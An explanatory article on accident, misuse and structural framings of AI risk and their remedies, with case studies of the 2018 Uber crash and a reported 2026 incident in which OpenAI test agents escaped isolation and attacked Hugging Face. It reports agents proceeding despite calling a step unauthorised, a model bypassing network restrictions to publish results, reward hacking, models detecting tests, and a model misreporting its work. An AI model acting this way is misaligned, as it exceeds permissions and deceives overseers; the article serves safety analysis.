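# Remedies for AI risk under the accident, misuse and structural framings

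## The three framings of AI risk and the remedies matched to them

AI risk is the possibility that developing or using artificial intelligence (AI) will harm people. Writers on AI policy often sort such harms into three kinds. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do wrong. Structural risk arises where competition and other incentives push even careful, well-meaning people toward choices that end badly.

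People who sort risks this way usually match each kind with a remedy, meaning any technical, legal or political measure that lowers the risk. The usual remedy for accidents is research that makes systems more reliable. For misuse, it is restricting access to dangerous capabilities and deterring wrongdoers. For structural risk, it is coordination through domestic regulation and international norms or institutions.

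Accidents and misuse each had a literature before anyone added a structural framing of AI risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, which learn from data. This can happen, for example, when designers specify the wrong objective function, the formula that scores a system's success. The paper treated accidents as practical problems with existing techniques, and therefore as a matter for engineers, at a time when much public discussion was about superintelligent machines.

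Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added the structural framing in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare. They wrote that the prevailing division of AI risks into misuse and accidents had been useful but missed a great deal. For instance, AI's possible effect on nuclear deterrence fitted neither category.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the accident, misuse and structural framings "perspectives". Both words suggest that an analyst can look at one event in more than one of these ways.

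The accident framing treats a harm as the result of an AI system behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. The standard case is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Such failures become more worrying as companies build AI into vehicles and energy systems, and engineers struggle to foresee how a complex, opaque learning system will fail. The matching remedies are technical. Researchers try to make systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into their behaviour, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not end in catastrophe.

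Under the misuse framing, a harm is the work of a person who used AI to do wrong, though the system itself may work perfectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the examples of deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video, images or audio) used for political disruption or phishing, and of drones that navigate and recognise targets by themselves and so could be used as mobile bombs. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same capability can be used for honest and dishonest purposes. The remedies therefore try to keep the capability from the wrong people, for instance by reviewing research before publication, or to deter those people with punishment.

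Under the structural framing, a harm results from incentives and competition that would have pushed most actors the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced it with the example of the European railways, which on one prominent reading helped to cause and widen the First World War. Armies mobilised by train, and the schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. Many scholars argue that the war came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, and a government that fears its neighbours has little room to wait under such a timetable. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates a mechanism without proving that it operated in 1914.

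AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system were used in the fighting. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state having a secure second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. By improving the collection and processing of data, AI might let one state track another's missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them. A state that feared this would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. They saw similar mechanisms in cyber operations, where stronger attack tools would give states more reason to break into each other's networks pre-emptively, and in the economy, where AI might favour large firms or make it more attractive to replace workers with machines.

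Existing pressures also influence how people build and use AI. The article's military example comes from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. Work knew about the accident risk, but knowing about it would not have removed the pressure.

### What would have had to be different

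Analysts link a framing to its remedies by asking what change would have prevented the harm. Under the accident framing, they imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Under the misuse framing, they imagine a malicious person with different motives or incentives, or with less access to the technology. In either case, a change in one agent's behaviour would have greatly lowered the chance of harm, and the remedy is whatever would bring about that change.

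The structural framing instead assumes that in many situations, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. A more patient minister in 1914, for example, would still have faced the same mobilisation timetables and neighbouring states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving. The remedy then has to change the situation, which usually means changing the behaviour of many actors together.

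This reasoning also supports their complaint about AI policy. They argued that the accident and misuse framings tend to focus on the last step in the causal chain, the system that behaved unexpectedly or the person who abused it. Policymakers who share that focus turn to ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culpable individuals. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

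| Framing | Matching remedy | Experts called on | Presumed owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Interpretable and robust systems; more careful engineering | Machine-learning scientists and engineers | The company that builds the system |
| Misuse | Review before publication, limits on access, punishment | Specialists in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology | Developers and researchers who hold the capability; states that punish |
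| Structural | Regulation, liability law, shared norms and institutions | Social scientists and historians | Legislatures, agencies and courts at home; no single body between states |

A remedy's owner here is the body with the authority, means and reason to carry it out. The last column is the least certain part of the table, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe explicitly named such bodies only for structural risk. For accidents, they said that efforts by single companies or countries suit problems such as accidental algorithmic bias. For misuse, the owners follow from the measures, since whoever holds a capability can restrict it and states carry out punishment.

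Even the bodies that the article does make responsible for remedies are weak. Domestic regulators often lack resources and competence, and there is no legitimate authority above states to impose a good scheme on all of them. It is therefore least clear who would organise the remedy that depends most on joint action. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and from the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both show that rivals have sometimes contained a technology's side effects, at least for a while.

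When the three terms are used without the argument behind them, it is easy to overlook the question of who is responsible for each risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal article on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last, and says that organisations developing and deploying AI need to manage them. A company can manage its own accidents, but its good conduct alone may have almost no effect on a structural risk as defined in 2019.

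### Later schemes

Writers since 2019 have mostly kept the idea that a category of risk should point toward its remedy, while redrawing the categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has four. Malicious use has an intentional cause, races between companies or militaries have an environmental or structural one, organisational risks have an accidental one, and rogue AIs, systems that pursue undesirable goals outside human control, have a cause internal to the AI. The paper attaches suggestions to each:

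- Against malicious use, it proposes carefully targeted surveillance and limits on access to the most dangerous systems.
- Against races, it proposes safety regulation and cooperation between nations and between corporations.
- Against accidents, it proposes a rigorous safety culture and safety research that advances faster than general capabilities.
- Against rogue AIs, it proposes more research on how to control AI.

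The accident category here covers more than the last causal step, since it traces accidents to an organisation's poor safety habits. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how the four sources contribute to one another. A company in a race might spend less on information security, and one of its systems might then leak to someone with malicious intent. The final act is misuse, but better security or a slower race would have prevented it as surely as a limit on access.

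Google DeepMind, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day), has a scheme built expressly around remedies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe is among the authors. They group risks by the factors that make one set of countermeasures differ from another, above all by who the adversary is:

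- In misuse the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- In misalignment the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give overseers a confident answer that survives their checks although the system has the information that the answer is wrong.
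- Mistakes have no adversary. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single agent at fault.

The harms that the 2019 article treated as accidents are either misalignment or mistakes, depending on what the AI system "knew", in a broad sense of the word. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, so that someone could in principle predict the harm from them. It counts as a mistake if the cause lies in outside circumstances that the system had no information about. Researchers can therefore look for misalignment by examining the model itself, but for misuse, mistakes and structural risks they have to look at the setting in which people use it.

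The choice of technical measures depends on the adversary. Against a hostile user, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use, admits only vetted users to dangerous capabilities, and guards the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Against a hostile AI, the developer looks for better ways to judge outputs that people cannot easily check, trains the model on a wider range of situations, and treats it as an untrusted insider in case the training fails. In the July 2025 podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, one of the paper's authors, told Filan that a company can check a customer's history in the outside world for evidence of intentions but has no comparable record for a model.

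Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan, for different reasons. They judge that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged deployment and automatic checks on an AI's actions, makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They make an exception for military uses, where competitive pressure could lead states to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. This is a large exception, because it means that structural pressure can defeat the remedy for mistakes.

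The plan leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own approach and because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. It defines them as harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls, which is a sharper version of the 2019 counterfactual. If that is right, a developer's technical plan is the wrong place to look for remedies. The omission doesn't imply that the risks are small. Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category than the others and describe governance as at least as important as technical work. They also admit that their misuse measures depend on governance, since an adversary shut out by one developer can switch to a less secure system from another.

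They also warn that the four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave some risks out. Albanie told Filan that the areas are mainly useful for organising countermeasures. He added that the approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up bit by bit across many actors, perhaps across several developers' systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is the nearest thing to an official scheme. Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report covers two of them, effects on labour markets and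 on human autonomy.

"Systemic" in this report is narrower than "structural" was in 2019, because it covers only what AI does to society. The pressure on developers to put speed before risk management appears elsewhere, among the reasons why any of the risks is hard to manage. The report describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and manipulation is an example. Criminals use AI-generated content to trick people out of money, which is malicious use. Companion apps tuned to hold users' attention can foster psychological dependence even though nobody set out to harm the user. Bengio and colleagues drop the three categories in their chapter on remedies and arrange it by type of measure: risk-management practices, technical safeguards and monitoring, the special problems of models whose weights anyone can download, and the resilience of society when other measures fail.

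Some other recent work still sorts risks in order to find remedies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risk by who or what is primarily responsible. Its stated aim is to understand where to intervene, though it acknowledges that some scenarios combine these risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists customer checks, stronger model security and the disruption of malicious uses as measures against deliberate harm, and better accountability and the analysis of past failures as measures against unintentional harm.

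Work that starts from the remedies tends to group them differently. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts measures into governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability, with 23 subcategories. It draws on 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which criticises the catalogue for relying on published literature and extends it with responses to real incidents. None of the four headings is accident, misuse or structure. One subcategory covers commitments that limit in advance how a company may develop or deploy a model, which could work equally well against a terrorist and an unreliable system.

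How well a category points to a remedy therefore depends on how the analyst assigns the category. If the analyst asks what change would have prevented the harm, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend, the category points to the remedy almost by definition, because the analyst has already worked out what would have prevented the harm. If the analyst goes by what is visible at the end, such as a machine that failed or a person who did wrong, the category only predicts the remedy, and the prediction can be wrong. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that engineers under commercial pressure had switched off an emergency brake. Policymakers, developers and regulators mostly classify risks in this second way, while the causes are still in dispute, so it remains an open question whether knowing the category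 of a risk tells them the remedy.

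## How to tell which remedies a case calls for

The surest way to choose a remedy is to work out what would have prevented the harm. Three questions help with that:

1. Did anyone intend the harm?
2. If not, did the people responsible foresee it, or should they have foreseen it?
3. Would another competent actor in the same position have done the same?

If someone intended the harm, the misuse remedies apply. If nobody intended it but a more careful person would have seen it coming, the organisation responsible needs technical or organisational remedies. If any competent actor would have done the same, the remedy has to change the rules or incentives for everyone in that position, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued.

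More than one answer can apply to the same case. The leak that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, for example, involves a malicious user, a developer that skimped on security and a race that pushed it to do so. Several people or organisations contribute to most harms, and an analyst should ask the questions about each one because the answers often differ.

### Degrees of foresight

The law distinguishes more degrees of foresight than "accident or not". A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post about the structural framing, sets out a five-step scale. The comment simplifies, since legal systems define the steps differently, and it gives only definitions. The examples and remedies in this table are inferences from those definitions, applied to a hypothetical company whose chatbot tells people to take the wrong dose of a drug.

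| Step | Example | What a remedy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An employee sets the chatbot to give wrong doses in order to hurt people | Deny access, punish |
| Oblique intent (a known side effect) | The company knows that some users will get wrong doses and sells the chatbot for the revenue | Make the harm cost the company more than it earns |
| Recklessness (a known chance) | Tests showed that wrong doses were possible, and the company went ahead | Penalties, and someone with the authority to stop the release |
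| Negligence (a chance the actor should have known about) | The company never tested for wrong doses, though a competent company would have | Required testing, safety staff, incident reporting |
| Accident (nobody could have expected the actor to know) | The company tested carefully and an unheard-of fault appeared | Research into how such systems fail |

The comment counts only intentional harm as misuse. If "accident" means everything else, it covers four situations that need different remedies. A company that knew the danger and went ahead already had the information more research would provide, so it needs a reason to stop or someone who can stop it. Reliability research is the main remedy only on the bottom step.

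### The dispute over the categories

The ladder leaves out incentives, and writers disagree about how to include them. Clarke and Whittlestone hold that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate class of risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but it is useful to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

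Clarke and Whittlestone give misinformation as an example. Whoever uses a language model to produce it has bad intent, but researchers also have reputational reasons to publish the models and methods that person uses. The same harm therefore has a misuse remedy and a structural one. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that some risks need neither malice nor incompetence. For example, companies and armies could hand more and more control to AI systems because they could not otherwise keep up with competitors. Clarke and Whittlestone add that a writer can call such cases a category, as long as the writer says so and accepts vague boundaries.

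The AI researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), which asked people to stop dividing risks in two this way without caveats. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), above all human extinction, and he thinks the large majority of it is structural, as with climate change. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, which excuses people who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects the culprits to be somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. In legal terms that is recklessness, which neither word describes well.

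Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thinks "structural" is the word that sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he also worried that people who hear "accident" may conclude that the remedy is just for developers to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will keep pushing developers toward less caution.

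Steven Byrnes, who also writes about AI safety, defended the distinction because it helps newcomers. When he says that an AI might kill everyone, people tend to assume, even after many corrections, that he means somebody will want it to, so he needs a word for a catastrophe that nobody wanted. He also pointed out that calling something an accident does not rule out blame, since the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of it. Krueger accepted that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Byrnes agreed that some risks are neither accident nor misuse. If two states each used advanced AI to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and the AI systems would have done what their designers wanted.

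Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" suggests, and people evidently hear it differently. Krueger's claim that care by developers will not be enough is the part that matters for remedies. It concerns whether other competent developers would act the same way, which a choice of words cannot settle.

Changing the vocabulary also has a drawback. When one commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", another, Rob Bensinger, warned that engineers who do not feel reckless would decide that the term does not apply to them. His warning is a good reason to judge foresight by the information people had, such as alerts and test results, more than by their state of mind.

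### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the last seconds. These timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

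- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds the classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software discarded an object's past movements at each change, so it could not predict her path. Its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- At 1.2 seconds, the system recognised an emergency. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, to give it time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over.
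- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator took the wheel. For most of the last six seconds she had been looking down toward the place where she kept her phone.

The car also had an emergency brake from its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate how well the brake would have worked. Still, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing it.

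Accounts differ on why Uber limited emergency braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing nine months before the NTSB adopted its report, said the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The reasons in the NTSB's report are technical. Uber said it delayed braking because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. Uber and Volvo both said that their radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. The technical obstacle was not permanent, because Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving after the crash. These explanations are compatible with commercial pressure, but the NTSB did not list such pressure among the causes. The crash is therefore weaker evidence for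 the structural framing than its use as a standard example suggests.

Nobody intended the death. The NTSB by regulation assigns no blame, but its findings put Uber above the bottom step of the ladder for foresight. Uber expected its unfinished system to fail sometimes but did not manage that risk adequately. It also failed to recognise how readily an operator stops watching a machine that usually works, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency.

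Whether someone else would have done the same depends on which actor the analyst considers:

- **The operator.** The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Another person alone in that seat for hours might well have looked away too, so replacing her would have done little.
- **Uber.** Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its test crews to one operator less than five months before the crash, while Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two. Uber's unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. A competitor in the same business had kept the extra safeguard, so the market did not force Uber to drop it.
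- **Arizona.** The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. In the absence of federal safety rules, some other states had written requirements of their own.

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It addressed the other five to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona and the association of state motor-vehicle administrators, calling for companies to submit safety plans and for officials or experts to assess them. These five measures fit the accident framing because they require careful engineering. They are also structural, because they would apply to every company, including one whose managers would rather skip the work. The case did not call for a misuse remedy, and the NTSB recommended none.

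The commentators who first blamed the car's vision system were partly right, because the software never recognised a pedestrian. But a better classifier would have left the single operator, the disabled brake and the weak oversight in place for the next unforeseen situation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well the models could exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

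METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

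No person wanted the attack. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But "accident" is a poor description of the agents' conduct, which is misalignment rather than a mistake in the scheme of Shah and colleagues. METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their tasks. OpenAI found that one agent described the next step as unauthorised in its written reasoning, but went ahead after another agent sent a go signal. Some other agents refused to take part.

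OpenAI had more reason to foresee the breach than the word "accident" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

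In its summary, published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered" an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could have triggered". The difference matters legally because "should have known" is the test for negligence. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. That may excuse those leaders, but it also shows that the organisation did not pass on what its staff had seen.

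OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure the models' full capability, and another competent developer with that aim would probably have done the same. But OpenAI could still have monitored the agents. It was already using automated monitors to read the models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, and it did not run them on these tests.

This behaviour is not unique to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases of major developers' agents defying users' wishes, escaping a test environment or fabricating results. The total includes much smaller offences as well as serious escapes, so it is not a count of attacks like this one.

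OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face announced or demanded the following remedies. The framing in the last column depends on whose conduct the remedy would change.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate test systems from the internet, their host machines and internal services | OpenAI | Accident |
| Attack these barriers continually in simulation to find weak points | OpenAI | Accident |
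| Monitor the reasoning of highly capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests | OpenAI | Accident |
| Train models to stop at impossible tasks, keep to their permissions and distrust unauthorised instructions | OpenAI | Accident |
| Check alignment throughout a model's life, even if the model is only for internal use, with thresholds for stepping in | OpenAI | Accident |
| Settle who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run; pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | OpenAI | Accident, at the negligence step |
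| Pause some training while safeguards improve | OpenAI | Accident; structural if rivals pause too |
| Investigate jointly and notify the owners of other affected services | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Accident |
| Lock away the model behind most of the attack and tighten control of model weights | OpenAI | Accident and misuse |
| Report the software flaws to the vendor for repair | OpenAI | Accident and misuse |
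| Give Hugging Face and other defenders access to models with strong cyber capabilities | OpenAI | Misuse |
| Work on safety in the open, with broad access to AI for all defenders | Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue | Misuse and structural |
| Have the whole industry keep its systems under human control | OpenAI | Structural, though only an appeal |
| Track incidents at AI companies, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst | METR | Structural |

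Classifying the case as an accident led OpenAI to measures that would probably have helped. In its later experiments, running a model with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results probably overstate how well the same measures would catch something new, because OpenAI was testing its own systems and had improved its monitors after learning what to look for. METR did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies.

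The accident label is less useful for choosing remedies for other companies. OpenAI can enforce measures only on itself, and it expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. It also warns that other people may use such capabilities deliberately. The next attack of this kind could therefore be misuse by someone with no interest in training the agents to stay within their permissions.

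The measures that would reach every developer depend on companies' goodwill. After the Uber crash, investigators from an agency with a mandate from Congress could address recommendations to a federal regulator. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR acknowledged that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgment calls in editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to invite anyone.

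### When the harm returns

If the same harm recurs with a different actor, the case was misclassified. If Uber had only dismissed its operator, another operator would sooner or later have looked away from the road. If one company builds a proper safety programme and another then kills a pedestrian while testing without one, the remedy was too narrow. If the harm recurs with the same actor, the classification may have been right but the remedy too weak.

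When an accident recurs elsewhere, incentives may be to blame, or the second actor may simply not have known about the danger. If it didn't know, publishing what happened could be enough. If it knew and went ahead because caution would have taken time or money, more information will not help, and the remedy has to change the incentives. OpenAI's August reports make these two explanations easier to tell apart. A developer that has read them can hardly claim ignorance if its agents then escape in a similar way, so that escape would be stronger evidence of structural pressure than one that happened before the reports.

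Waiting to see whether a harm recurs is a poor test if the first occurrence could be catastrophic. Near misses can provide the same information with less harm, as long as someone outside the company hears about them.

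## Remedies for accidents: reliability research, testing and safety cases

A developer that treats a risk as an accident tries to find and remove the cause before anyone gets hurt. It specifies the behaviour it wants, trains the system to behave that way, and tests the result before release. It limits what the system can access, monitors it in use, and reports incidents so that later systems avoid the same fault. Finally, it gathers the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

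Shah and colleagues recommend reducing mistakes by making AI more capable and by keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. A more capable version of their power-grid agent, for example, would be more likely to find out that the line needed maintenance. But capability helps less against misalignment, because a more capable system is also better at getting around obstacles.

### Specifying and training the behaviour

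OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the document's detail and openness but strongly criticized its long-term implications.

Even a detailed specification leaves room for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a way past its network restrictions and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

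Training can also teach the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks, and an automated grader rewards success. If the grader has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to have AI agents and human reviewers look for faulty training tasks, and to have staff adjust the graders to penalise reward hacking.

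OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders. If a grader rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model might learn to write such reasoning while still misbehaving, and people would lose a way of catching it. Shah and colleagues have the same worry about training a model on a monitor's verdicts.

### How much a clean test proves

A failed test is strong evidence because it shows that the failure can happen. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

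A clean test is weaker evidence, and a calculation known as the rule of three shows how weak. Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any value of p that would have made their clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

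(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
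| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test alone cannot show that. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

For a chatbot that occasionally gives a clumsy answer, a bound of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough. For a failure that would be unacceptable even once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure, which is rarely practical when each trial takes an AI agent hours. The rule also doesn't help against hostile users, who search for an input that causes a failure.

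Even these modest bounds assume that the trials are independent. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each without a failure, but whether the system fails depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 trials would. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1 in 10. Agents that communicate during their tests, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, violate the independence assumption more directly.

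### When test and use differ

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under test conditions. If 1% of real situations are of a kind the developer never tested, and the system fails in half of those situations, it will fail in at least 5 of every 1,000 real uses. That is five times the bound from 3,000 trials without a failure. More trials under the same conditions would lower the calculated bound without making the system safer.

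Models can behave very differently in tests and in real use. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack, the test conditions brought out far more dangerous behaviour than the customers' set-up did. By contrast, internal use of its long-running model revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

Tests provide weaker evidence if the model can tell them from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to do this and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only a tenth of the trials then show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the bound on its failure rate in that case rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.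 If the model recognises every test, a clean result sets no limit on how often it fails in real use.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason before acting about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Covert behaviour in tests fell sharply but did not disappear. The trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer. They could not rule out that it accounted for some of the improvement.

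OpenAI now recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further work when the rate reaches a set level. This tracking is useful but incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Developers can also make tests more like real use. After its long-running model failed in use, OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It then trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is fair evidence that the repairs worked on known faults, but weaker evidence that they would work on new ones, since the set was small and OpenAI had chosen situations in which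 the model had already misbehaved.

All of this takes time that companies may be reluctant to spend. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article, executives told two employees who were worried about monitoring that tests had to proceed quickly to meet release dates.

### Limiting what the system can touch

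Because tests cannot rule out rare or disguised failures, developers also try to make failures less harmful. The main technique is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can run programs without reaching anything outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers around the company's models in training. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff find gaps before a model in training does.

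Barriers are useful only if the developer sets them up correctly. OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 tightening its defences, but on 20 September a model in training reached the outside world through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

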